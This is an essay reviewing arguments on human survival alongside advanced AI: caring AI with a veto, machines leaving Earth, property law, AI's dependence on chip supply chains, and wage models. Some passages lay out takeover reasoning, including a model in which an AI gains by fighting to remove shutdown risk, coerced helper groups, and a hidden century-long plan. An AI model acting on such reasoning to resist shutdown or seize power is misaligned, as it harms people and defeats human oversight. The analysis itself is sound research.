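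The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable its consequences are for the person affected. A veto blocks every action that scores below 0.5, so long as a better one is available. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Handing it over scores 0, and continuing the child's own task scores 0.2 because by the next step it will be too late to help safely. Replacing the water is the only action the veto allows.

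The veto is there because weaker arrangements can fail when the child's own reward grows. If the child multiplied each action's value by its care score, a harmful action worth 20 points with a score of 0.2 would come to 4 and outscore a harmless action worth 3. No reward is large enough to override the veto. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, and they completed all 270 episodes of a separate speech task without a harmful word.

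Balogh's result supports Hinton's view that developers can build care separately from ability. He also proves that a learner whose objective and inputs leave out what happens to the other person will develop the same way however the harms are labelled, so care has to come from outside. But the guarantee holds only while the veto and the rules for updating the network are protected. This protection is a form of control, and under premise 2 control has failed. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, and he didn't test a child that was more capable than its mother.

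Hinton also expects some AI systems to go rogue, and thinks that only caring AIs could restrain them. So it wouldn't be enough for one developer to build a caring AI. The caring systems would together have to remain strong enough to deal with the rogue ones. Nobody is close to this yet. In September 2026 Hinton said of present systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal they are given (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

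### Being left alone

Samuel Butler hoped that machines would be kind to people because they needed them. According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett's 2024 forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues instead that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. A machine that depends on human power stations has a motive to control the people who run them. Once it has its own power stations, those people are no longer useful to it, and they may no longer be much of a threat. Barnett also argues that people who only want material goods take few resources to satisfy, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by hurting them.

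Animals compete fiercely for food and space, but Morris (2025) argues in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* that this is a habit of creatures that have to eat other living things. An AI doesn't, so it need not inherit our taste for zero-sum contests. But plants don't eat other living things either, and they still compete for light. Trees grow tall largely because other trees would otherwise shade them. Morris concludes that humans and AI should negotiate rather than live apart.

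If the problem is that humans and machines compete for room on Earth, the machines could leave. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, questions whether an advanced machine intelligence would need Earth in the long run. Machines can work in places that would kill a person, and the best sites for collecting energy and shedding heat may be ones where nobody would want to live. His example is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in its carbon dioxide and water ice, plenty of metals and minerals in its rock, and plausibly nuclear fuel. The machines would import precision parts and specialized tools from Earth at first, and gradually learn to make them. Potapov thinks this could take several decades to a century.

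For most of that time the machines would depend on Earth's economy, and a war would cut off their supplies. Potapov connects this to a model by the researcher Saklakov, in which an AI under human control risks being shut down at every step and can remove that risk by force, at a one-time loss. As a made-up example, suppose an AI earns 1 point for each step it keeps running, and values every step 1 percent less than the one before. Running undisturbed forever is then worth 100 points. With a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step, staying peaceful is worth only about 50, so the AI gains by fighting if it would lose less than about 50 points in the fight. If moving its industry off Earth cut the risk to 0.1 percent, peace would be worth about 91 points, and the AI would gain by fighting only if it lost less than about 9.

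In reality the risk would fall slowly, and Potapov's whole argument is qualitative. He also cautions that neither side may be able to make promises the other believes, and that a route off Earth doesn't make an AI benevolent.

This proposal begins with something like a temporary partnership, which the machines are working to end. It therefore counts as an alternative to premise 3 only in its later stages, which are also its weakest. By then the machines would have little need to fight for their own safety, but they would also no longer depend on supplies from Earth, so they would have less to lose by attacking people. Human survival would then depend on whether the machines still wanted something that people have.

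Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing if the AI could achieve its goals without taking anything from them. But he argues that it probably couldn't if more resources would always help it achieve those goals. The machines could take what people live on without a war, by outbidding them for it.

Distance from machines would give humans only limited protection, because Earth gets most of its energy from the Sun. Computers need mass and energy, and *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Machines trying to maximize their computing would eventually try to use the Sun, wherever they had built their factories.

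Perhaps superintelligent machines would leave Earth its small share of sunlight anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against this hope in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). If the machines surrounded the Sun with collectors, they would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its output by leaving a gap for Earth. The same proportion of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77.18, and Arnault will not send you that just because he can afford it. Yudkowsky argues that a rich civilization likewise has no reason to give something up merely because the amount is small.

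Yudkowsky is right that being able to afford something isn't a motive for doing it. But rich people do give away money they won't miss when they care even slightly about the cause, and his conclusion that superintelligent machines won't leave Earth a little sunlight depends on the machines not caring at all. A commenter in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a forum discussion of his post, quotes that condition and agrees that the conclusion follows if it holds.

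How much an AI would have to care about people to leave them their sunlight depends on its goals. If each extra unit of energy is worth less to the AI than the last, the final two-billionth of the sunlight is worth almost nothing to it, and even faint concern for people would be enough. If every unit is worth as much as the first, the AI has to give up a meaningful amount of something it wants, and the more it can do with the energy, the more it has to care about people to leave it to them. Nobody knows which description would fit a superintelligence.

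An indifferent AI might also spare people out of caution. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, suggests that preserving humanity would let the AI later discover reasons to value it. Extinction can't be undone, so the argument should appeal to any agent that is unsure of its own values. But it supports keeping some humans more strongly than keeping all eight billion, since a few thousand people in a reserve might be enough.

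### Living on what people own

The comparison with Arnault leaves out the difference between refusing to give and taking. He can refuse to give a stranger $77, but he isn't allowed to take $77 from the stranger, however much richer he is. Earth already has its sunlight, so the machines would be taking it.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could protect people in much the same way. His 2009 blog post *Prefer law to values* argues, in Mohseni's summary, that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values. Humans could then live like retired people, on income from what they own, without having to be useful to the machines or loved by them.

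In a fast-growing economy, a modest amount of property might be enough to live on. At a return of 20 percent a year, $10,000 becomes about $2.4 million in thirty years. What that would buy depends on the price of food and energy, which the machines would also be bidding for, so owning a farm would be safer than having the money to buy food. People who owned nothing would need charity or a share of taxes on those who did. This plan therefore requires people to settle who owns what before their labour loses its value, and it would work much better for those who own property than for those who don't.

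It is harder to say who would enforce the law once humans no longer could. Mohseni sees two possibilities. Another AI might do it, in which case people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. Or the machines might be built so that they cannot break the law, which is itself a form of alignment. Either way, he argues, people would still need AI that serves human interests, but the need would shift to whatever enforces the law.

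A defender of Hanson's view could reply that AI systems might enforce property law for their own benefit. A society of many AI systems would have its own disputes over energy and materials, and secure property would let them trade rather than fight. If they seized everything humans owned, each would have reason to doubt that its own property was safe. Younger people today could outvote or overpower retired people and take their savings, but they mostly don't, partly because their own savings depend on the same rules. Some legal scholars would strengthen this interest by giving AI systems contract and property rights.

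I find this reply persuasive only up to a point, one might say, if history is any guide.

European colonial powers kept careful property law among themselves while they took land from the people they colonized. This did not make their own titles less secure, because everyone could see which group the exception covered. Machines could make the same kind of exception for humans. Hanson's route is more promising the more entangled human and machine property are, because taking one would then damage the other.

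### What people would still decide

People could survive by any of these routes and still lose the power to decide their own future. Some people building AI accept that loss. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that after moving to San Francisco, she found that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that he could see no other path once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everyone dying.

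Teslo calls this view "handoverism" and, like Zvi Mowshowitz, rejects it. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends it. He would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and humanity, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, and how people would remain useful to one another. People would be comfortable, but they would no longer choose their civilization's direction.

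An essay from Forethought, a research organization, makes a serious opposing case. It argues that if people hand decisions to AI, they should choose systems that reflect carefully on what is right, even where this leads far from current practice. Otherwise AI might lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, some of which are probably badly wrong. But this is an argument for better decisions, and people would have to recognize good moral reasoning beyond their own to trust it. A related Forethought discussion raises the question of whether we could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy.

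Hinton's proposal leads most directly to benevolent rule by AI. He prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie quotes him. That permanence troubles his critics. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and friend of his, objected at the Las Vegas conference that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency.

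A good mother lets her child make more decisions over time. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, draws on work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik to argue that good care develops the other person's ability to act for themselves, while bad care makes them passive. Rousse would judge AI systems by whether people still get to practise working out what matters to them, committing to it without guarantees, and making and keeping promises to each other. An AI that drafted every argument and picked the best option every time would take away those chances to practise, even if the help was kindly meant.

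So a caring AI might leave people a great deal of freedom. But a child eventually grows up and can refuse its mother's help, whereas humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. One of Hinton's slides described people realizing "their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* (2026). Their freedom would last only as long as the AI thought it good for them. If they could never regain control of the larger decisions, they would be disempowered, even if they were all happy.

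Under Hanson's laws, people would keep their private choices, such as where to live and what to do with their income. Their say in public decisions would be less secure, because someone has to change the laws when they need changing. The Forethought discussion notes that if digital minds came to vastly outnumber humans and deserved political rights, liberal-democratic principles might themselves favour handing over power. Humans would then be a small minority and could not defend their rights by voting.

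Separation would leave people the most freedom to make their own decisions. If the machines left Earth, humans could govern themselves much as they do now, but they would have no say over anything beyond Earth and no way to make the machines keep to the arrangement. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that AI would at first let people decide matters it cared less about, and later narrow that freedom. Mohseni's reply to Barnett also applies here. An AI that ignores people might satisfy those who want only food and comfort, but anyone who also wants to be able to correct the AI would need one that cared enough to accept correction.

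## What AI needs from humans, and for how long

At present, AI stops running if people stop maintaining it. This gives people a crude protection that doesn't depend on whether machines would care for them, ignore them or respect their property. How strong it is depends on which people AI needs and how soon machines could do their work.

### From quartz to electricity

The silicon in a chip has to be extremely pure, and so does the quartz crucible in which manufacturers melt it. They dip a small seed crystal into the melted silicon and slowly draw out a single large crystal called an ingot. The American Ceramic Society describes the quartz from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, as the purest natural quartz known, at 99.999 percent silica. Two companies there supply about 95 percent of the world's ultra-high-purity quartz, according to Semiconductor Digest. Estimates for broader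 grades are lower. Konvoy's *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026) puts the share of the town's two mines at 70 to 90 percent of high-purity quartz, while CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* attributes about 85 percent of 2023 shipments to three producers, one of them Chinese. The chip industry had a brief scare in September 2024, when the remains of Hurricane Helene hit Spruce Pine. Both companies stopped work, and floods tore out more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line.

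Other companies slice the ingots into wafers. Chip factories, or fabs, then use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers and etch them, layer by layer. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced printing machines. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng on AI's dependence on chipmaking, estimates that a new fab costs $20 billion to $40 billion. Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain maps 109 stages with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

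The finished chips go to data centres. A few thousand sites hold most of them, as Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) describes, and draw gigawatts of power. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so pumps and fans have to run constantly to carry it away. People operate the power stations, bring them fuel, mend the lines and make the spare parts. Saville (2026) warns that data-centre hardware depends on computer-controlled machine tools, and that the supply of people to operate them is running out.

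AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues in a blog post that an AI that killed everyone today would also be killing itself. The power grid would fail, and the chips, which last about five to seven years, would wear out. If chips last six years, an AI population has to replace about a sixth of them every year to stay the same size. A clever enough AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself, but it couldn't be confident of this without practice, and people would find it much easier to notice an AI practising chip manufacture than one lying about its goals.

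A commenter under the post rightly complained that it ignores obvious ways around these difficulties. An AI wouldn't have to keep the whole present-day system going. If it could run on a thousand chips, it could power them with solar panels and take spares from the millions that people had left behind, which might give it decades to learn how to make new ones. This would still be risky, and an AI with long-term goals would have little reason to try it while people were willing to keep building what it needed. An AI without such goals might not mind destroying itself, but AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seize power.

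### The point at which AI could do without people

The idea of self-sufficient AI comes from a January 2026 essay by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Her definition covers chips, factories, power supplies and robots as well as the AI systems, and requires that together they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely without people. The machines would first have to repair and replace everything that keeps them running, then expand by mining quartz, making wafers and chips, and constructing buildings and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, and might have to protect themselves against rarer dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

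An AI could have all the necessary abilities and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose it could build and maintain power stations by operating robots, but people still did that work themselves. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on deployment as well as ability, so people could in principle keep AI dependent on purpose.

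Cotra expects the delay between ability and deployment to be short. She thinks that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, fabs and their suppliers will race to automate because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the industry back by more than a couple of years. If she is right, the warning sign that AI Impacts relies on may be of little use. People would be alarmed by an AI that was secretly learning to make chips, but companies would be teaching AI to do so openly and for profit.

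It may also be hard to tell how close machines are to doing without people, because they can do most of the work in an industry long before they can do all of it. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses the example of farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machines but by 100 percent without people, because the machines would sit idle. She says machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all unaided, and "supremacy" when removing people would increase output. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a human teammate can avoid doing harm only by agreeing with the program about every move.

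Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and supremacy about three years after that. She thinks the resulting systems will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Producing AI without people would then mostly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

### Ten years or fifty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks that last step will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Lee, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and her essay allows that it might take only five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

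Lee is more doubtful about AI's bodies than about its intelligence. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can grip something firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they lack the data to train robots. One reply is that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as many self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar and lasers.

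Cotra leans towards thinking that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. A September 2026 result from the robot maker Figure gives her some support. Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tasks such as folding towels, making beds and tidying living rooms. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 percent of the trials, while a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. The comparison was between models rather than bodies, so training accounts for the improvement. But a robot that fails at housework nearly half the time is not ready to maintain a power station, and for harder work the hands may turn out to be the greater limitation.

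Lee worries about robots' durability as much as their dexterity. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee remembers seeing Starship's delivery robots six years ago and writing that they seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, maintenance and thin profits are the reason. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), even AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most humanoid robots, describes long-term maintenance as a separate challenge from building a working prototype.

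Lee also expects companies to avoid the problem by using simpler machines. A robot arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the parts. If machines do 99 percent of a job and a person does the rest, production can grow enormously without AI becoming self-sufficient. Lee would therefore take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even ones with clumsy hands, as an early sign that he was wrong.

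Their numbers are rising quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. The year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to Counterpoint figures in Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial site. But most of these robots weren't replacing workers in the industries that AI depends on. More than 60 percent of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode (2026) reports a different count of about 19,100 robots, with more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" uses. The two breakdowns may be closer than they look if "commercial" includes robots that greet shoppers or dance at events.

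Companies that use humanoid robots are starting small. The logistics company GXO plans to install up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

Growth at this rate could produce a great many robots within Cotra's ten years. Lee thinks that once a good enough prototype exists, reaching 100 million or a billion robots would take ten to twenty years. If factories make 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made about 100 million by the end of 2036, 51 million of them in the final year. If each robot lasts three years, about 90 million will still be working then. If each lasts a week, only about a million will be. Industry forecasts are somewhat slower. TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, or about 70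 percent growth a year. At that pace, the total would pass 100 million in 2039. On these figures, manufacturing growth alone doesn't explain why Lee's median is fifty years. The timeline depends far more on whether the robots are good enough to begin with and how long they last.

Even good robots would need know-how. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the workers know was never written down. For instance, thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because chips are in such demand that automating the work would be profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI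 could do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The chipmaker GlobalFoundries is an early test of this. Since April 2026, two four-legged robots at its Singapore plant have walked nearly 900 kilometres and carried out more than 90,000 inspections, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026) reports that in early 2027 the company will also start testing Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid, in the robot's first trial outside the car industry. The companies haven't said what Atlas will do there. But inspection is routine work, and Lee's argument is about what an experienced engineer does after an inspection finds something strange.

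AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines something like bacteria, built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen and able to multiply within hours. AI would then not need mines, chip fabs or manual labour. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way to do something like this, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that airplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. Most of the disagreement is about how quickly a mind much better than ours could invent new technology, which robot sales don't measure.

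### Keeping people for their hands

AI might be able to run an economy by telling people what to do. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can see what they see and direct them. The AI would still need human bodies, but no longer human expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do all physical work at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

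Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs left for humans are scattered across the world. They include working at a mine in Chile and climbing a telephone pole or crawling under a building to connect a cable.

Cotra guesses that the *present* AI population needs tens of millions of people. That is at most roughly 1 percent of humanity, although the true share would be higher if the estimate doesn't count the farmers, doctors and teachers on whom those workers depend. AI therefore already needs only some humans, and depending on chip engineers in Taiwan would give it no reason to look after a pensioner in Peru. The risk of a takeover also grows as the number of people AI needs falls. Cotra points out that if AI needed only a few thousand people or a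 few hundred, it could take over with the help of a small group that it had coerced or won over.

AI wouldn't necessarily treat the people it needed well, either. Barnett argued that an AI that depends on people has a motive to control them. Plantation owners depended on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to prevent escapes. Dependence gives workers bargaining power only if they can refuse to work. A fab engineer with twenty years' experience is hard to replace, but refusal would be less effective if workers took instructions through earpieces, because almost anyone could take over from them.

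AI might not have to force people to build what it needs. The biophysicist Gregory Stock observes that people already work late into the night to build data centres, chip factories and power stations, and that countries compete to build more. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), an extract from his book, Stock imagines a superintelligence that wants to be rid of people and waits a century while they build the robots that will replace them. It then switches itself off and starts up again after the population, which can no longer live without it, has collapsed. Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios. But if one came about, a century of good service from the AI would give people no warning, because an AI that meant to keep them would have behaved in the same way.

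AI may also depend on people as customers. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng predicts that AI will automate office work first and cause mass unemployment. Demand would collapse, and the chip industry would lose the money it needs to operate. dnhkng argues that a universal basic income would restore household spending, but not corporate investment or government research funding. Neither humans nor AI could then safely abandon the other. The weak point is the assumption that the money must ultimately come from a human economy. Cotra says AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced AI chips. AI-run businesses could in principle sustain those chip orders by trading with one another.

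### What people could offer a self-sufficient AI

People might still be useful to a self-sufficient AI, but only if a machine couldn't supply the same thing using fewer resources than it takes to keep people alive.

At a meeting in Tokyo in July 2025, someone asked Hiroshi Yamakawa what AI needs from humans. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he answered that biological societies have developed robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AI, which has no precedent for this, could use them as a reference. But a reference is useful mainly until someone has learned from it. An AI could study how living things cope with damage and build whatever worked into machines. If it wanted to keep some living examples for later study, it could choose mice or forests instead of people.

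In a stronger version of the idea, humans serve as caretakers. A blogger who writes as A. Nobody suggests that a superintelligence might keep humans in case a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse disabled its machines. A backup is useful if it still works when the original fails. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance per century of a disaster that disables every machine. A second set of similar machines would fail too, so the risk of permanent shutdown would stay at 1 percent. A human crew that could restart the machines half the time would cut that risk to 0.5 percent.

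But an AI could also use backups other than people. It could store spare robots, switched off, in shielded vaults deep underground, where they would need no food. It could build some of its machines on different principles, perhaps including the partly biological ones that Cotra imagines. A. Nobody concedes that AI wouldn't truly need humans and that they would at best be one more layer of redundancy. Humans might also rebel, a risk that spare robots in a vault wouldn't pose.

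Even if AI did want human caretakers, it would not need most people. According to A. Nobody, it would keep the smallest population that could do the job, control who had children, and raise people to be so content that they never thought of resisting. The species would survive, but only in numbers that suited the AI and without any power to change its plans.

The English scientist James Lovelock thought humans and machines would share an interest in keeping the Earth cool. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things together help to keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would come to think thousands of times faster than people, but that an overheated planet would still be ruinous for them. Because the Sun is slowly getting hotter and living things help to cool the Earth, he believed the machines would have good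 reason to preserve them.

Lovelock's argument that machines would need living things to keep the Earth cool gives them more reason to preserve plankton than people. Forests and marine algae take up carbon dioxide, while humans are currently adding it. Machines that valued the cooling could keep the algae without keeping us. They would also have time to find a substitute, such as a sunshade in space, because the Sun brightens over hundreds of millions of years. Heat and pollution from their own industry would affect them much sooner, and Cotra lists both among the things a self-sufficient AI might have to adapt to. But it could adapt by building tougher machines instead of keeping the climate mild, and data centres may be able to run in conditions where wheat can't grow.

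The common interest would disappear altogether if the machines moved off Earth, as Potapov proposes. Stock thinks they would prefer space anyway, and that Earth offers AI almost nothing except its people and the materials they mine. A self-sufficient AI would not need people to mine those materials.

People could offer AI their knowledge of what impresses them, which would be hard for any machine to replace. At the same Tokyo meeting, Hitoshi Matsubara, who has long worked on programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess, said that AI continues to learn from human games and human values, such as what makes a win impressive. The programs now play far better than any person, but people are still the authority on what impresses people. That knowledge is valuable only to an AI that wants to impress people and so already cares what they think.

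## Whether trade protects the weaker partner

A superintelligence might gain from trading with people even if it could produce everything they offer. Economists have known for two centuries that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Some writers conclude that humans could always have paid work, however capable AI becomes. Trade would then give AI a reason to keep people fairly well off even if it cared nothing for them.

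### Why the better worker hires the worse one

Economists call the principle comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in the work that requires it to give up the least other work. The economics writer Noah Smith applies the idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. Suppose one unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as an AI doctor, or $2,000 as an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour and would produce much less in any other job, say $20 as an engineer.

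If the AI sees the patient and the human does the engineering, they produce $1,020 between them. If the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200. The AI is five times better at medicine, but it gives up $2,000 of engineering for each hour it spends on medicine, so they produce more by leaving the patient to the human.

The example depends on computing being scarce, because the AI would do both jobs if it had units to spare. Smith thinks computing will always be scarce in this way. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. He expects this to hold even if chips get cheaper, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for them. People could keep doing many of today's jobs for better pay, because their customers would be rich.

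Many readers of Smith's March 2024 essay took it as a promise that good jobs would last. In his 2026 repost, Smith stresses that he had only called this possible, and that it requires a limit on AI that doesn't also limit humans. Computing may be such a limit, but energy isn't, because people need it too. If more energy were enough to produce more computing, he warns, the profitable choice might be to "starve human beings" and use the energy for AI.

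Something similar happened to horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper, but they also took up city land and people's time, which were worth more in other uses once there were motor vehicles. Smith also gives human examples. Farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

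Smith thinks AI won't starve anyone because governments would probably stop it and because computing is hard to produce even with plenty of energy. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have barely changed, so the obstacles must lie in chipmaking itself. This is a good argument about the present, but a self-sufficient AI would by definition have overcome those obstacles. If people had lost control of AI, their governments might not be able to ration its energy either. In the repost, Smith calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need, which means that the law protects people and trade works only because of it.

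### Gaining from trade without earning a living

In the doctor example, the human gains from any wage above $20, which is all the hour would otherwise earn. If food and rent cost $50 for every hour worked, a wage of $30 is a gain from trade and still too little to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this objection: comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every kind of job.)

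In the past, when wages fell too low to live on, people died of hunger, workers became scarcer and wages recovered. Barnett points out that AI workers would remove this floor under wages, because they could keep working for as little as the cost of their energy.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that wages settle at the cost of the computing that would do the same work. Suppose there is now enough computing for AI to see patients as well. The human doctor does a fifth as much in an hour as one unit of computing, so hiring her for an hour saves a fifth of a unit. If a unit is worth $600 in its next best use, nobody will pay her more than $120 an hour.

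In Restrepo's account, people don't keep any essential job to themselves because the supply of human work is fixed while computing keeps growing. If only humans could produce food, an economy with a thousand times as much of everything else would still have the same amount of food. AI therefore takes over all the work on which growth depends. People may keep other work, such as crafts or live performance, because, as Fortune (2026) reports his argument, most of what people do isn't important enough to bother replacing. This protects their jobs more than their pay, because someone would automate the work if the wage rose above the cost of the computing.

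Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit as society gets richer, but in Restrepo's basic model it levels off. Doubling the computing eventually just doubles output, so each unit is worth the same as before and wages stop rising. Wages could rise again if AI also improved technology, because each unit of computing would then produce more, but their share of total income would still shrink towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, as many as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. In the long run, computers might reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

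But a tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good living, and Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market would have to pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs something else in limited supply, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think materials, space and energy may well be limits of this kind. They also note that his comparison starts from a world with no automation, whereas today's workers already live with a good deal of it and could lose from further automation.

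Much of the disagreement about wages concerns these scarce resources. If workers, machines and land all doubled, output would double and wages would stay the same, but if land stayed fixed, each worker would produce less. In the standard formula that Barnett uses, if a tenth of income goes to land and everything else grows *n*-fold, wages are multiplied by *n*^(−0.1). A thousandfold expansion halves wages, and a ten-billionfold expansion cuts them to a tenth.

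That pressure would build slowly, and better technology could offset it for a long time. Barnett nevertheless puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within twenty years and 2 in 3 within a hundred. In the near term, he worries instead that AI workers could multiply much faster than the factories and railways they need, which would make every worker less productive.

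Wages can also collapse quickly in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which ranks tasks by how much computing they need and assumes that machines take over those that need the least first. Wages rise initially because the economy becomes more productive and still needs people for the remaining tasks. They fall when too many people compete for too few of those tasks. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages start to drop steeply when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and they fall by about 85 percent. If there is an endless supply of tasks too hard for machines, wages can rise forever, unless production also depends on a fixed resource such as minerals. If that resource takes a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

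Smith recommends this paper and points out that wages in it don't fall to zero, but a positive wage can still be too low to live on. Barnett expects that people could live comfortably on dividends, welfare payments or charity instead, which brings the question back to what they own and who enforces their claim to it.

### Bargaining over a shared resource

These models assume that AI, or whoever owns it, pays the market price for what it uses. Mohseni drops that assumption. In his model, humans and AI divide a single stock of resources, and how well each does depends on its bargaining position.

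Humans get a share *x* of the resources, and their payoff is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is their productivity, or how much good they can get from resources. Before AI, humans have everything (*x* = 1) and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. AI makes people more productive. If *s* rises to 5, they need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as before.

The AI gets the rest. Its output is its share multiplied by its capability, κ, provided that humans receive enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they don't, its output falls to a fraction θ of that amount. θ measures the AI's independence from humans, ranging from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

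Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people and that keeping them at work takes a tenth of the resources. On its own, the AI would produce θκ. If it gives humans a share *x*, it produces (1 − *x*)κ, so it gains only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. Humans gain only if *x* is more than a fifth. Both can be true only while independence is below 0.8. In general, the condition is

θ < 1 − max(*x*ₕ, *x̄*),

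where *x*ₕ is the share humans need to match life before AI and *x̄* is the share that sustains their work.

Capability drops out of the condition because κ multiplies both of the AI's options. An AI a thousand times more capable would face the same limit if it depended on people to the same degree. The condition also implies that comparative advantage guarantees little. If people add anything to the AI's output, θ is below 1 and there may be something to trade, but they have to add more than a fifth to stay as well off as before.

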